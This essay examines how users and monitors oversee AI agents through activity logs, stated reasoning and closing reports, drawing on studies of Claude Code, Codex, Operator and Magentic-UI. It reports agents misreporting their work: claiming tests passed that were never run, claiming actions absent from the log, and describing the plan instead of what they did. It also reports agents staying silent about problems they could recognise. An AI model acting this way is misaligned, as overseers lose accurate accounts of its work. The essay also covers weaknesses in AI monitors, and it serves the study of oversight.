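Providers can shorten a display that users have come to depend on, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. In February 2026, users complained that the agent had begun hiding the names of the files it read. This was true of the default display, where lines such as "Read 4 files" had replaced the names. The shorter lines were not entirely new, since the changelog mentions "collapsed read/search groups" on 27 January. The dispute is relevant to search agents because file names give a programmer roughly the same information that web addresses give someone using a search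 agent.

Cherny explained on Hacker News why Anthropic had shortened the display. The first version of Claude Code could run unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, but newer models often ran for minutes, hours or days, and users had complained that the output was overwhelming. Anthropic had tested the shorter display internally for over a month. Cherny wrote that most users preferred it, but that it had "missed the mark" for some.

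One of those users had often interrupted the agent to give it more context after seeing which files it was reading. A chief technology officer, who pointed out that files containing the word "payment" could belong to unrelated parts of a business, wanted to see in the first three seconds whether the agent was looking in the right place before turning to other work. Several asked what anyone could do with only the number of files. The traveller has the same problem with "Found 10 results", because a count doesn't show which sites the results came from.

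Anthropic brought the names back in two ways. From 17 February, according to Anthropic, the display showed the current file or search pattern while the agent was processing it. Cherny's team also changed "verbose mode", an optional setting, to show file paths and moved the longer output behind a keyboard shortcut. He later conceded that they should probably have renamed the mode, because users who remembered the old version expected it to show far too much text. Anthropic's later documentation still includes the verbose setting, so users who know about it can see the names.

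The model's reasoning is harder to see. *UI & Display*, an unofficial copy of the settings documentation, describes an interface that reduces the model's thinking to a collapsed stub unless the user turns on summaries. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic developers grow uneasy over Claude Code autonomy and hidden chain-of-thought reasoning* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report on workshops in London, where developers noted that recent versions no longer displayed the model's thinking.

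Small display faults can also mislead people who rely on the log. In February alone, Anthropic fixed a progress indicator that overstated how many tools the agent had used, a fault that hid fatal errors, and another that made the text between actions disappear.

### Stated reasons and faithful explanations

Even if the display included everything the model wrote, the stated reasons might not be what determined its choice. A reason such as "Meets all four requirements" can be true even when the model's choice depended on something else.

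To find out whether an explanation is faithful, a researcher has to change one feature of the input, run the model again and see whether the choice changes. If it reliably does, but the explanation never mentions that feature, the explanation leaves out something that mattered. In the Lisbon search, the researcher could swap the web addresses of two suitable hotels. If the agent then switched hotels and again wrote "Meets all four requirements", the address would have decided the choice, and the traveller could not have learned this from the log.

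Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023. They arranged worked examples so that the correct answer was always option A. This pulled the models towards A on new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. The same year, Lanham and colleagues altered the written reasoning, for instance by inserting a mistake, and checked whether the final answer changed. If the answer stayed the same, the model probably had not depended much on what it had written. They found that this dependence varied widely between tasks.

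Both studies used models that are now several generations old, and neither tested how agents choose web sources, but they are still a reason for caution. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites both as evidence that a model's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its answer.

Stated reasons can still be useful. In Song and colleagues' study, one agent's reference to "typical Walmart pricing" showed that the shop's name had played a part. A Claude Code user on Hacker News said they could step in when the model's thinking listed several things to examine and the model then went ahead without doing so. This check works even if the reasoning is unfaithful, because the user compares a stated plan with the actions that follow.

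Asking a model about its preferences is less dependable. Khan and colleagues also asked models directly which of two sources was better, and compared each model's stated ranking with the one they had inferred from its choices. They used Kendall's tau, a standard measure of agreement:

Kendall's tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose a model's stated ranking of three booking sites is A, B, C, but its choices rank them B, A, C. The two rankings agree on two of the three pairs and disagree on one, so tau is 1/3. Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones.

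How closely stated preferences matched actual choices varied widely between models and between types of source, and the stated preferences were generally more extreme. When asked directly, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour news sources with fewer followers on X, but its choices favoured those with more. Stated preferences and choices agreed better on the h5-index, a measure of how often researchers cite a journal's recent papers. Models consistently preferred higher values, both when asked and when choosing.

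A model's account of its own preferences is therefore sometimes right, but the user cannot tell when. If the traveller asks the agent whether it favours Booking.com, they would have to check the answer with the kind of experiment they were trying to avoid by asking. Khan and colleagues asked models about sources in general, so their results do not show how often the reason shown beside a particular choice is unfaithful.

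### The closing report

A user who comes back to a finished run may read only the agent's final message. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of a run that message covers, using 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, mostly Claude Code. They compared the agent's stated plan, the logged commands and the final message.

A language model split each closing report into separate claims. Simple rules matched a claim to an action if both named the same file or command, and a language model matched the claims that the rules could not. On average, the claims referred to 9.4% of the actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical closing report had only four claims, so the report could not have covered every action.

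The researchers also gave a model only the closing report and asked it to list the types of action the agent had taken. Its lists averaged 0.20 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and invented items. Closing reports were about equally uninformative whether or not the agent had kept to its plan. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the reports omitted only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions, so a thin report is almost no warning to the user that something has gone wrong.

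Some claims in agents' closing reports also have no supporting action in the log. The researchers read 99 of the claims that the rules had failed to match and found support in the log for 36. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had only searched the test files and never run them. In another, it reported sending its changes to a shared repository, but the log contains no such command. The sample left out the claims that were easiest to match, so it does not give a failure rate for closing reports in general.

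The language model judged 66 of the same 99 claims to be supported, far more than in the human reading. The two agreed so poorly that the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts on the full collection. If a provider used a second model to check an agent's summaries, that model could also judge too many claims to be supported.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether closing reports drift towards the plan when the agent departs from it. They reduced each record to a sequence of action types, such as read, write and execute. P stands for the plan, L for the logged actions and R for the closing report. LCS is the length of the longest sequence of steps that two records share in the same order, and vertical bars give the number of steps in a record:

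divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

repair = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads and edits the file, skips the tests, and then reports doing all three. It carried out two of the three planned steps, so divergence is 1/3. The report matches the plan completely, but only two thirds of it matches the run, so repair is also 1/3. A positive repair value means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

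Agents abandoned 28% of their planned steps on average. Repair, which measures how much more a closing report resembles the plan than the agent's actions, had a median of zero. But repair tended to be higher in sessions that departed further from the plan (rank correlation 0.55), and in those that departed furthest, closing reports tended to resemble the plan more than the actions.

Part of this correlation follows from the definitions. If the agent carries out every planned step in order, any sequence that the closing report shares with the plan must also appear in the log, so repair cannot be above zero. When the agent abandons the plan, the definitions do not require repair to be positive, so the results from those sessions are more informative.

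The plans and closing reports may also resemble each other partly because of how the researchers classified the steps. They sorted the steps in both texts by wording, but sorted the commands in the log by tool name. A word such as "check" would therefore put a step in the same category whether it appeared in the plan or the closing report.

All the sessions involved programming, where a user can at least rerun the tests. In a hotel search, drift of this kind might lead the agent to describe a comparison across several booking sites because it had planned one, even though it had looked at only one page of results. The traveller would need the list of actions to notice the discrepancy.

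### Choices that nobody points out

An activity log can include an important choice without marking it as important. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that drops incomplete records from an analysis, which can change the population that the results describe. Dropping nine hotels is a similar choice. The researchers built AgentMonBench, a set of 300 tests of whether an AI monitor can identify such choices in software projects and point to the evidence.

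One hundred of the tests come from real sessions in which the user later objected to one of the agent's decisions. In one example, the agent's clean-up risked deleting data the user wanted to keep. The monitor received the session up to, but not including, the objection. Working from the original record, the eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions. For three of the models, the average fell from 67% for the shortest third of the records to 42% for the longest third.

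In another hundred tests, the researchers changed how a program behaved without causing its existing tests to fail. One change made a scoring program accept answers with a similar meaning, although its documentation required an exact match. The monitors had to find the altered code and explain the difference. Their explanations scored between 0.13 and 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the remaining tests, the researchers deleted requirements from a project's instructions, and the monitors had to identify what the code did that the instructions no longer specified.

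Sun and colleagues also tried organising the evidence before the monitor read it, grouping entries from the real sessions by the user's request, the agent's action and its response. The share of sessions in which monitors cited correct evidence rose to between 37% and 61%. Monitors still missed the evidence in many sessions, even with access to far more than an ordinary activity log.

These figures measure how well monitors find unmentioned choices, not how often agents fail to mention them. The real sessions include only choices that a user eventually noticed, so the benchmark may leave out the ones that are hardest to spot.

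Sun and colleagues ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on five research tasks adapted from documented problems. In one task, checks of a connection to an outside service had passed only because they reused saved responses. Codex did not tell the user about the main problem in any of the tasks, but it reported all five problems when the researchers added review steps that directed it to look for them. Five chosen cases cannot give a general rate, but they suggest that an agent may not report a problem it can recognise.

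### Tamper-evident logs

The company that runs an agent could also edit the log afterwards. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable. Kuan's open-source package, halo-record, does this with a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data, and even a small change to the data produces a different one. Each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

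hash of entry 5 = H(entry 5, hash of entry 4)

H is the function that computes the fingerprint, or hash. If someone changed the hotel's name in the fifth line of the mock log, the hash stored with that line would no longer match, and anyone with the file could find the mismatch by repeating the calculation. Changing the stored hash as well would only move the mismatch to the next line.

A hash chain can show that nobody altered or reordered the entries after the software wrote them, but not that the software wrote every entry. As Help Net Security explains, an operator who controls the whole file could also delete an entry and recompute the hashes to produce a consistent chain. To detect this, an outside witness has to store the number of entries and the latest hash at regular intervals. If the witness had stored these values for all seven lines of the mock log, a shortened version would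 not match.

Even a witness cannot detect an action that the software never recorded. If the software logged only "Found 10 results", the hash chain would protect that line, but the log would still lack the names of the hotels.

Halo-record also keeps sensitive details out of the log by storing only hashes and a redacted summary of the inputs to an agent's tools. But this could prevent the traveller from reading the exact query and noticing that it omitted the price limit. The query cannot be recovered from its hash, which only lets someone who already has the query confirm that it matches.

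### What a complete and truthful list omits

Suppose a log contained every query, all ten results and every page the agent opened, and nobody had altered it. The traveller could see that the agent had chosen a hotel at €130 a night over one at €120. If the hotels differed only in price and booking site, the choice would suggest that the agent's preference for the first site was worth more than €10 a night, but the log would not show whether the figure was €11 or €100.

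Real hotels also differ in other ways, such as distance from the station and reviews, so a single choice may not even show that the booking site mattered. A list of actions doesn't show how much weight the agent gave each difference. Researchers can estimate these weights only by repeating a choice under different conditions, as Buecheler and colleagues did with prices. If the log included the model's raw thinking, the traveller could read what the model wrote about the booking site, but would still have to find out whether that account was faithful.

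The list also leaves out sources that the agent never retrieved. A guesthouse that the search service ranked eleventh would not have reached the model. Neither would one whose page advertised a "lift" if the service had matched only the words "step-free". A careful reader of the logged query might think of other words that the agent could have tried. But the traveller would have to search again to find the guesthouse, which is the work they had asked the agent to do.

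## Watching an agent while it works

If the log updates during the run, the user has a chance to stop a mistake before the agent builds on it. To do that, the user has to look at the right step, understand it, judge whether it is a mistake, and act in time.

The mock run for the Lisbon hotel lasted 45 seconds from the first search to the answer. The results arrived at 14:02:07 and the agent opened the first page at 14:02:15, so it did most of its filtering in eight seconds. If a fuller log had shown all ten listings at 14:02:07, each 30 words long, a traveller who reads four words a second would have needed 75 seconds to read them. The agent would have finished half a minute before the traveller did.

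To stop a mistake, the user must see the step, understand it, judge it and act. A user who manages each of these 80% of the time, provided the earlier ones went well, would stop 41% of mistakes (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). A perfect display would mainly help the user see and understand the step. If it made both certain, the figure would rise to 64%, because the user would still have to judge the step and act.

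How long the user has to catch a mistake depends on what the agent does next. Passi and Singh point out that things can go wrong when an agent turns a goal into a plan and when it turns the plan into actions. If the agent leaves the price limit out of its first query, every later step starts from the wrong list of hotels. An agent writing a long research report may take a term from the first page it opens and search for that term next, so one poor source can lead to others. In a single short search, a traveller who notices the problem at the end has lost less than a minute.

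### Earlier research on supervising automation

Researchers described the difficulty of supervising machines long before language models existed. In 1983, Bainbridge identified an "irony of automation" in which operators lose skill and awareness as a system becomes more capable, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris examined the "out-of-the-loop" performance problem. People who watch a system instead of doing the work lose situation awareness, the ability to perceive and understand what is going on, and are then worse at taking over.

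*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies this research to AI agents. It adds that an agent's user has to pursue their own goal and supervise the system at the same time. It also warns of anchoring, where people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. For example, a traveller may read "Selected: Hotel Miradouro Azul" before looking at any hotels. The paper argues mostly from studies of other kinds of automation and describes the evidence on agents themselves as still emerging.

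Some of that evidence comes from very small studies. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite one in which four software engineers became less engaged as a task went on and overlooked details in their assistant's output. In a preliminary study of 12 people, Dissanayake and colleagues found that users could describe lapses in their oversight but often did not notice them at the time. If that holds more widely, a traveller whose attention has drifted from the log may believe they are still watching it.

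### People watching an agent on manipulative websites

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared how well people protected themselves from dark patterns when they used websites alone and when they watched an agent do so. Dark patterns are interface designs that manipulate people, such as a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data. The researchers built 16 tasks, each with one dark pattern, on sites modelled on popular shopping, social media and video services.

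In the first phase, six agents attempted the tasks without supervision. Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, was the most robust. It avoided 11 of the dark patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five.

In the second phase, 22 people each did eight tasks themselves and watched recordings of Operator doing the other eight. The researchers balanced the order and did not tell participants that the study was about dark patterns. Participants could pause a recording, signal approval by letting it continue, or signal disagreement by skipping it. The table gives the share of people who avoided some of the dark patterns.

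| What the website did | Person alone | Person watching Operator | Operator unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added an extra item to the shopping cart | 70% | 100% | Avoided it |
| Offered a choice with an unexpected result | 70% | 92% | Avoided it |
| Ticked a consent box in advance | 33% | 80% | Asked the user |
| Worded a consent question confusingly | 46% | 82% | Asked the user |
| Disguised relevant information | 20% | 33% | Asked the user |
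| Made optional registration look compulsory | 40% | 25% | Asked the user |

Averaged over all 16 dark patterns, the avoidance rate was 72% for people working alone and 85% for people watching Operator. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their published rates are higher with supervision in ten, equal in four and lower in two. Each rate comes from only about 11 people, so one person can change it by nine percentage points.

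The gain is evidence for keeping a person involved, but it doesn't show how much the watching contributed. People watching Operator scored between 91% and 100% on the 11 dark patterns it avoided by itself, but only between 25% and 82% on the five where it had asked the user. Those were the five lowest scores in that condition. Much of the average therefore probably reflects Operator's own good choices. Even so, in four of the five tasks where Operator had asked the user, people did better watching it than working alone.

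Tang and colleagues attribute the improvement to caution. Participants often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This helped them avoid some manipulations they had not identified. Seeing an agent's actions can therefore help users intervene even when they don't understand what is wrong, as long as the action looks odd.

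### How the split screen divided attention

Participants watched two panels side by side, one with the agent's plan in text and the other with its actions in the browser. Eight of them described switching back and forth, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly. Some relied on the plan alone.

Thirteen participants said they had to work out for themselves why the agent had made a choice. One saw it buy a product and assumed it had picked the cheapest. Tang and colleagues argue that this guesswork used up attention that participants could have spent examining the website. Adding reasons to the log might reduce the guessing, but it would also add text to read, and the reasons might not reflect how the agent actually chose.

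Participants also looked mostly where the agent went, a habit the researchers call attentional tunnelling. Four admitted they had noticed only the item the agent selected. Two inspected only the tab it opened and missed the alternatives in other tabs. "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones," one participant said. Another accepted the agent's choice of rubbish bags, then returned to the website and decided the bags might be too small.

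Asked whether they were aware of the dark patterns, participants answered "no" 66% of the time after watching the agent and 59% of the time after working alone. The difference is small, and watchers have less reason to notice a manipulation that the agent avoids. The interviews are stronger evidence of tunnelling, because participants named what they had failed to look at.

The agent's written reasoning sometimes contained a warning that an attentive reader could have used. In the first phase, Claude 3.7 Sonnet noted a duplicate item in the shopping cart and went to the checkout anyway. But no agent explicitly recognised more than six of the 16 dark patterns, so its reasoning would not have alerted a reader to most of them.

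Participants watched recordings, so they could reject what they saw but could not correct the agent and watch it continue. This limits what the experiment can show about whether users would act in time. The agents are also from 2025, and newer ones may handle these websites better.

### Preventing mistakes and correcting them

Watching every step is only one way to oversee an agent. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four strategies with 48 participants whose agents worked on live websites. The strategies varied in how they divided work between user and agent and in how closely they engaged the user.

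The choice of strategy had a more reliable effect on how often users encountered a problematic action than on whether they could correct one that was already visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but users' success at intervening during the run did not improve as much.

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 40 of 100 tasks and its users correct half of those mistakes, leaving 20. If a planning stage reduces the agent's mistakes to 20 and users still correct half, 10 remain. The number of uncorrected mistakes has halved, but users are no better at catching mistakes. A company that measured only the final results might wrongly credit the users for the improvement.

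According to Chen and colleagues, intervention also depended on whether users could recognise when a risky moment required their judgement, not just on whether they could stop the agent. For the Lisbon traveller, a plan to "search three booking sites" could prevent the agent from relying on only one. But if the agent then dropped a suitable hotel, no step in the log would mark that as a moment to intervene.

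Better signals can help people who are not watching all the time. For *Sidekick* (2026), researchers spoke to 15 users of generative AI tools and three experts on computer-use agents, which click and type on a screen. People used these agents either in the foreground, following their progress, or in the background while doing something else. The researchers then built a system that keeps users informed of the agent's state while they do other work.

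With this system, people got better results on the task they gave the agent. They knew more about its state and could intervene when errors occurred, without disrupting their own work. Visibility clearly improved oversight here. The system helps people look at the right moment, which is the first requirement of live oversight, but it can call attention to a problem only if the run shows some sign of it.

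People can also contribute to a run in ways other than spotting errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point to three earlier systems, Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, that performed better with human involvement than with full autonomy. In CowPilot, the agent asks for help when it gets stuck, so the user does not have to notice when help is needed. But an agent that passes over a hotel because of its booking site isn't stuck, so it has no reason to ask.

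### What people do in practice

Outside the laboratory, nobody tells users to watch the agent. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents such as Claude Code and Codex, then surveyed 115 to see whether the habits the interviewees described were common. Of the 107 who answered the questions about oversight, 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. One interviewee described this approach as "just hope it does the right thing".

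Practitioners seem to review an agent's changes more than they follow its steps. In the survey, 73.9% reviewed the changes manually, during or after the run, while 30.8% reviewed them step by step. Only 26.2% watched which files the agent read, the closest equivalent to watching which web pages a search agent opens.

In the same survey, more respondents said they interrupted, redirected or stopped an agent (69.2%) than said they checked the result once it had finished (52.3%), which suggests that people don't mostly wait for the end. Respondents could choose several answers, and someone who interrupts an agent once a month counts the same as someone who watches every run. The answers are self-reported, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually interested in agents.

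In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) found a similar mixture in interviews with 17 experienced developers. The developers set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, monitored it in real time and reviewed it afterwards. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe this oversight as spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* reports that one of those rules of thumb was to treat the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. This saves time but is risky, since coding agents often abandon part of their plan, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found. A traveller who approved a plan to compare three booking sites and then looked away could easily assume that the agent had compared them, even if it had not.

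People have understandable reasons for watching an agent more or less closely. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70.1% watched more closely when the work was important or risky, and 31.8% watched less closely once an agent had proved reliable. Lack of time, fatigue or too much information led 42.1% to skip some or all of the agent's reasoning. One interviewee felt that following the reasoning closely turned them from a user of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

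Practitioners nevertheless wanted to see more. Among respondents, 47.7% wanted greater transparency about the agent's activity, and 45.8% wanted a clearer view of what it had accessed. One interviewee imagined a map of the file system showing "where it went, where it passed through, what it saw". The most common of these requests, made by 57.9%, was for persistent information or audit logs, which people can consult after the run.

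Practitioners who skip much of the information they already have may still want more, so that the record is complete on the rare occasion when something goes wrong. Salerno and colleagues conclude that tools should make important actions easier to find instead of just displaying more. To do this for source choices, however, the provider would first have to decide which of nine rejected hotels was important enough to point out.

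### From clicks and code to choices of source

None of these studies measured whether people watching a search agent notice when it chooses sources badly. The attentional tunnelling findings probably apply best to search agents, because participants in that experiment watched an agent choose among products. If people overlook alternatives open in another browser tab, they are unlikely to think of a hotel that appears in the log only as part of "Found 10 results".

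The findings on interventions apply less well to source selection. Participants who worked alone noticed and corrected the extra item in the cart 70% of the time, because the cart visibly differed from what they wanted. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants readily caught visible failures but often missed silent defects. But when an agent drops a suitable hotel because of its booking site, the remaining hotels still look like reasonable results.

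Even a traveller who watched closely and suspected a preference would learn little from one choice. In the relabelling experiment by Song and colleagues, a hotel won about 60% of its contests when GPT-5.6-Luna saw it with a favoured address. Suppose the traveller thinks it equally likely that an agent has a preference of this strength or none at all, and then sees it choose the favoured site in such a contest. The probability that the agent has the preference rises from 50% to

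0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.545, or about 55%.

How much users learn from a log also depends on how well they know the material. Programmers can often tell from a file name whether an agent is looking in the right place, but most travellers do not know which booking sites have the best selection of hotels in Lisbon, so they would learn much less from the sites' names.

Some unsuitable sources, however, are easier to recognise than an unsuitable file. If the log shows that an agent is relying on an anonymous blog for a medical question, a user without medical training can object before the agent writes its answer. Watching live is therefore more promising for catching a bad source the agent uses than for noticing a good one it leaves out.

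## Checking the log after the agent has finished

Reading the log after the run removes the time pressure. The Lisbon traveller can spend ten minutes on steps that took the agent 45 seconds. Reviewing the log afterwards also suits how people hope to use agents. In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, eight of the 12 participants said they would do something else while the agent ran and review its work later.

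Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. They worked with Magentic-UI, a research agent that uses a web browser and lets people edit its plan before a run.

### A family's aquarium passes

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, so they could not watch any of them continuously. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. The family had two adults and children aged five and two, and planned four visits a year. The agent had to find each price, multiply the daily total by four and subtract the cost of the passes. Participants could correct the agent or try again, so a wrong result was a joint failure of the participant and the agent.

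Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six runs, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of the six users noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. The mistake is easy to miss because the result is still a plausible amount. Because the price counts four times, an estimate that is $5 too low makes the calculated saving $20 too low.

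The agent also made choices that the question left open. Ticket prices varied by day, and the three participants who noticed wanted different calculations, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, and residency affects the price. Only two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching when the agent made it.

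The agent's assumption about residency seems to have depended on the website's layout. On the aquarium's site, where visitors must tick a box to claim residency, the agent consistently assumed that the family were not residents. It consistently assumed that they were residents on the Seattle Children's Museum's site, which shows all its prices on one page. A user who saw only one of these answers would have had no reason to suspect that the page's design had influenced it.

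One participant did notice that the agent was "not on the official website, which kinda defeats the point", but did not intervene, adding, "I'm just gonna trust it." Two others also had concerns about what the agent was doing but decided not to check.

In another task, the agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, and one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the order. According to the log, the agent had added three items, but the cart contained only two. The participant believed the log, although the cart was in the browser beside it. This was the only failure in nine completed attempts at the task, perhaps because most mistakes in a cart are easy to see.

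The remaining task was to collect every tuna appetiser from a recipe website. Five of the ten completed attempts were wrong, usually because the agent had not scrolled down to the appetiser section, although its heading was visible. One participant received five of the six relevant recipes, noticed the gap and considered the result "probably good enough". A missing recipe matters little to someone choosing dinner, but the agent would have to do the same search for a user who needed all six.

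### Three shorter versions of the log

Nine of the 12 participants complained that the log was too long, repetitive or poorly divided. For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues therefore made three kinds of summary by hand:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions and their order.
- A short text explained the answer and outlined the process, with underlined words that opened the supporting screenshots.
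- A list set out the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, marked the ones the agent had met, and added the assumptions it had made along the way.

For the Lisbon hotel, "free cancellation" would be a requirement. "Considered only the first page of results" would be an assumption.

Twelve participants, eight of them from the first study, imagined returning to finished tasks and judged whether the agent's answers were correct. They could also say they had too little information to tell. Each format had three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, and the full log was always available.

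| Format | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of steps | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgments, so only three judgments separate each format from the next. Each format also had its own tasks, and those for the requirements list may have been easier. Participants spent over two minutes longer per task with that list, which could also explain some of its advantage.

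The scoring also differed between formats. The researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct reply for both of the wrong answers in the citation format, but for only one of the two in each of the other formats. The citation score may therefore be slightly too high.

Even with these reservations, the result is worrying, because people who had a clear flowchart of the agent's steps beside the full log still missed most of the wrong answers.

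### Why a reasonable-looking process misled people

Six participants said they accepted a wrong answer because the process seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Comparing the agent's process with one's own is a sensible way to test a plan, but the agent's mistake was often not in its plan.

One flowchart task asked for highly rated hikes in Yellowstone that at least three people with children had recommended. The agent's answer left out three of the four correct trails and included one that did not belong. Searching for hikes, opening their reviews and comparing their ratings are reasonable steps, and they look just as reasonable if the agent misreads a review or overlooks a trail.

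A flowchart can reveal that a step is missing. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. But if the agent had included that step and done it badly, the flowchart would have looked complete.

A reasonable process is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose that 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones come from runs whose steps look sensible. A user who starts out thinking that an answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, and then sees sensible steps, should raise the probability that it is right from 50% to

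0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54, or 54%.

These invented figures illustrate how a user can learn a lot about what an agent did while learning very little about whether it succeeded.

Supporting evidence similarly reassured people. Four participants cited the evidence on display as their reason for accepting a wrong answer, and one of them had seen support for every criterion they could think of. Others did not open all the screenshots behind a claim, or believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed something.

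Participants also used the process to find errors, so removing it did not solve the problem. Some became suspicious when the agent took a different route than they would have. With the requirements list, several felt lost without the order of events. Participants turned to the full log eight times with that list, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Eight participants ranked the formats by how well they expected each to support checking, and on average they put the full log first. However, it came last when all 12 ranked the formats by overall preference.

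### A redesigned log

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues kept the full log and added the requirements and assumptions to it. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown and a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant step and screenshot, with the important part highlighted. Readers could also follow links to the websites.

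Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the ordinary log and four with the redesigned one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. This time the researchers balanced the tasks across the two logs. Participants had about five minutes per answer, could use the browser freely, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Ordinary log | Redesigned log | Effect size (95% interval) |
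|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, all answers | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 | −0.23 (−0.84 to 0.35) |

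The effect size is Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages relative to how much individual results vary:

g = J × (average with redesigned log − average with ordinary log) / standard deviation

Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took 41 seconds less with the redesigned log. Their times had a standard deviation of about 62 seconds. The effect size, g, is the difference divided by the standard deviation, then multiplied by J, a correction slightly below 1 that matters most in small samples. J is about 0.97 here, so g is 0.97 × (−41/62), or roughly −0.65. The researchers counted 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

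The rise in accuracy from 73% to 77% amounts to two more correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either log, but accepted two more of the right answers with the redesigned one. In this sample, the new design helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more.

The change in confidence was more worrying. With the ordinary log, participants were 1.4 points less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, and that hesitation could have prompted them to look again. With the redesigned log, they were about equally confident in both cases.

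Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks contributed. They had based the ticks on the agent's own account, so if the log wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the list also showed a tick. A reader could easily have mistaken the tick for a second check. One participant was suspicious of how certain the ticks made the system appear, but another accepted a result because the steps, requirements and assumptions all made sense.

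### How much 12 people can show

A study of 12 people is enough to show that some users believe a false line when they read it in an agent's log, and that some see an unsuitable source and carry on. Their explanations also point to causes that a designer can address.

Such a study is much weaker evidence of how often these things happen. Even if the 12 aquarium attempts had been a random sample, 10 failures would be compatible with any true failure rate from about 52% to 98%. The sample was not random, because the researchers had chosen tasks that sometimes caused errors.

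Small samples also give imprecise estimates of differences between designs. Accuracy barely changed among these participants, but the interval for that change runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the redesigned log could still make other people considerably more accurate, or less accurate.

The researchers calculated intervals for nine effects. Only the interval for the increase in confidence when participants accepted a wrong answer excludes zero, and its lower end is 0.01. With nine intervals, one might narrowly exclude zero by chance. The estimate is also based on 11 judgments with each log, and some participants probably made more than one of them. The increase is a good reason to run a larger experiment, but it is not yet established.

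The participants and tasks could have affected the results in either direction. The participants were already familiar with AI agents, and many did the task themselves in the browser, which several said they would not bother to do in everyday life. Ordinary users might therefore catch fewer errors. On the other hand, half the answers in the third study were wrong, and the researchers preferred tasks that nobody could verify from a single screenshot, whereas many everyday answers are easier to check.

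The second study used GPT-4o and the third used GPT-5, so the agents are not current either. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes on such tasks, but that doesn't mean people would oversee them better. Passi and Singh argue that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because users become complacent and are less likely to notice the remaining failures.

### Checking facts and checking the search

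Participants in all three studies cared about sources. In the second, eight of the 12 paid attention to which sources the agent had used. Some objected when it relied on an AI-generated summary on a search page, or on the title of a website it had not opened. This is useful to learn from a log because the user can then open a better page.

Judging whether the agent had searched widely enough was much harder. In the third study, every participant felt that the agent had not been thorough on at least one task, and three wondered whether it had missed more legitimate sources. One said they were more or less trusting the agent to search completely: "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

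The traveller can confirm from one page that the Miradouro Azul offers free cancellation. Confirming that no cheaper hotel meets all four requirements takes more work, because they would need to know about every other hotel near the station.

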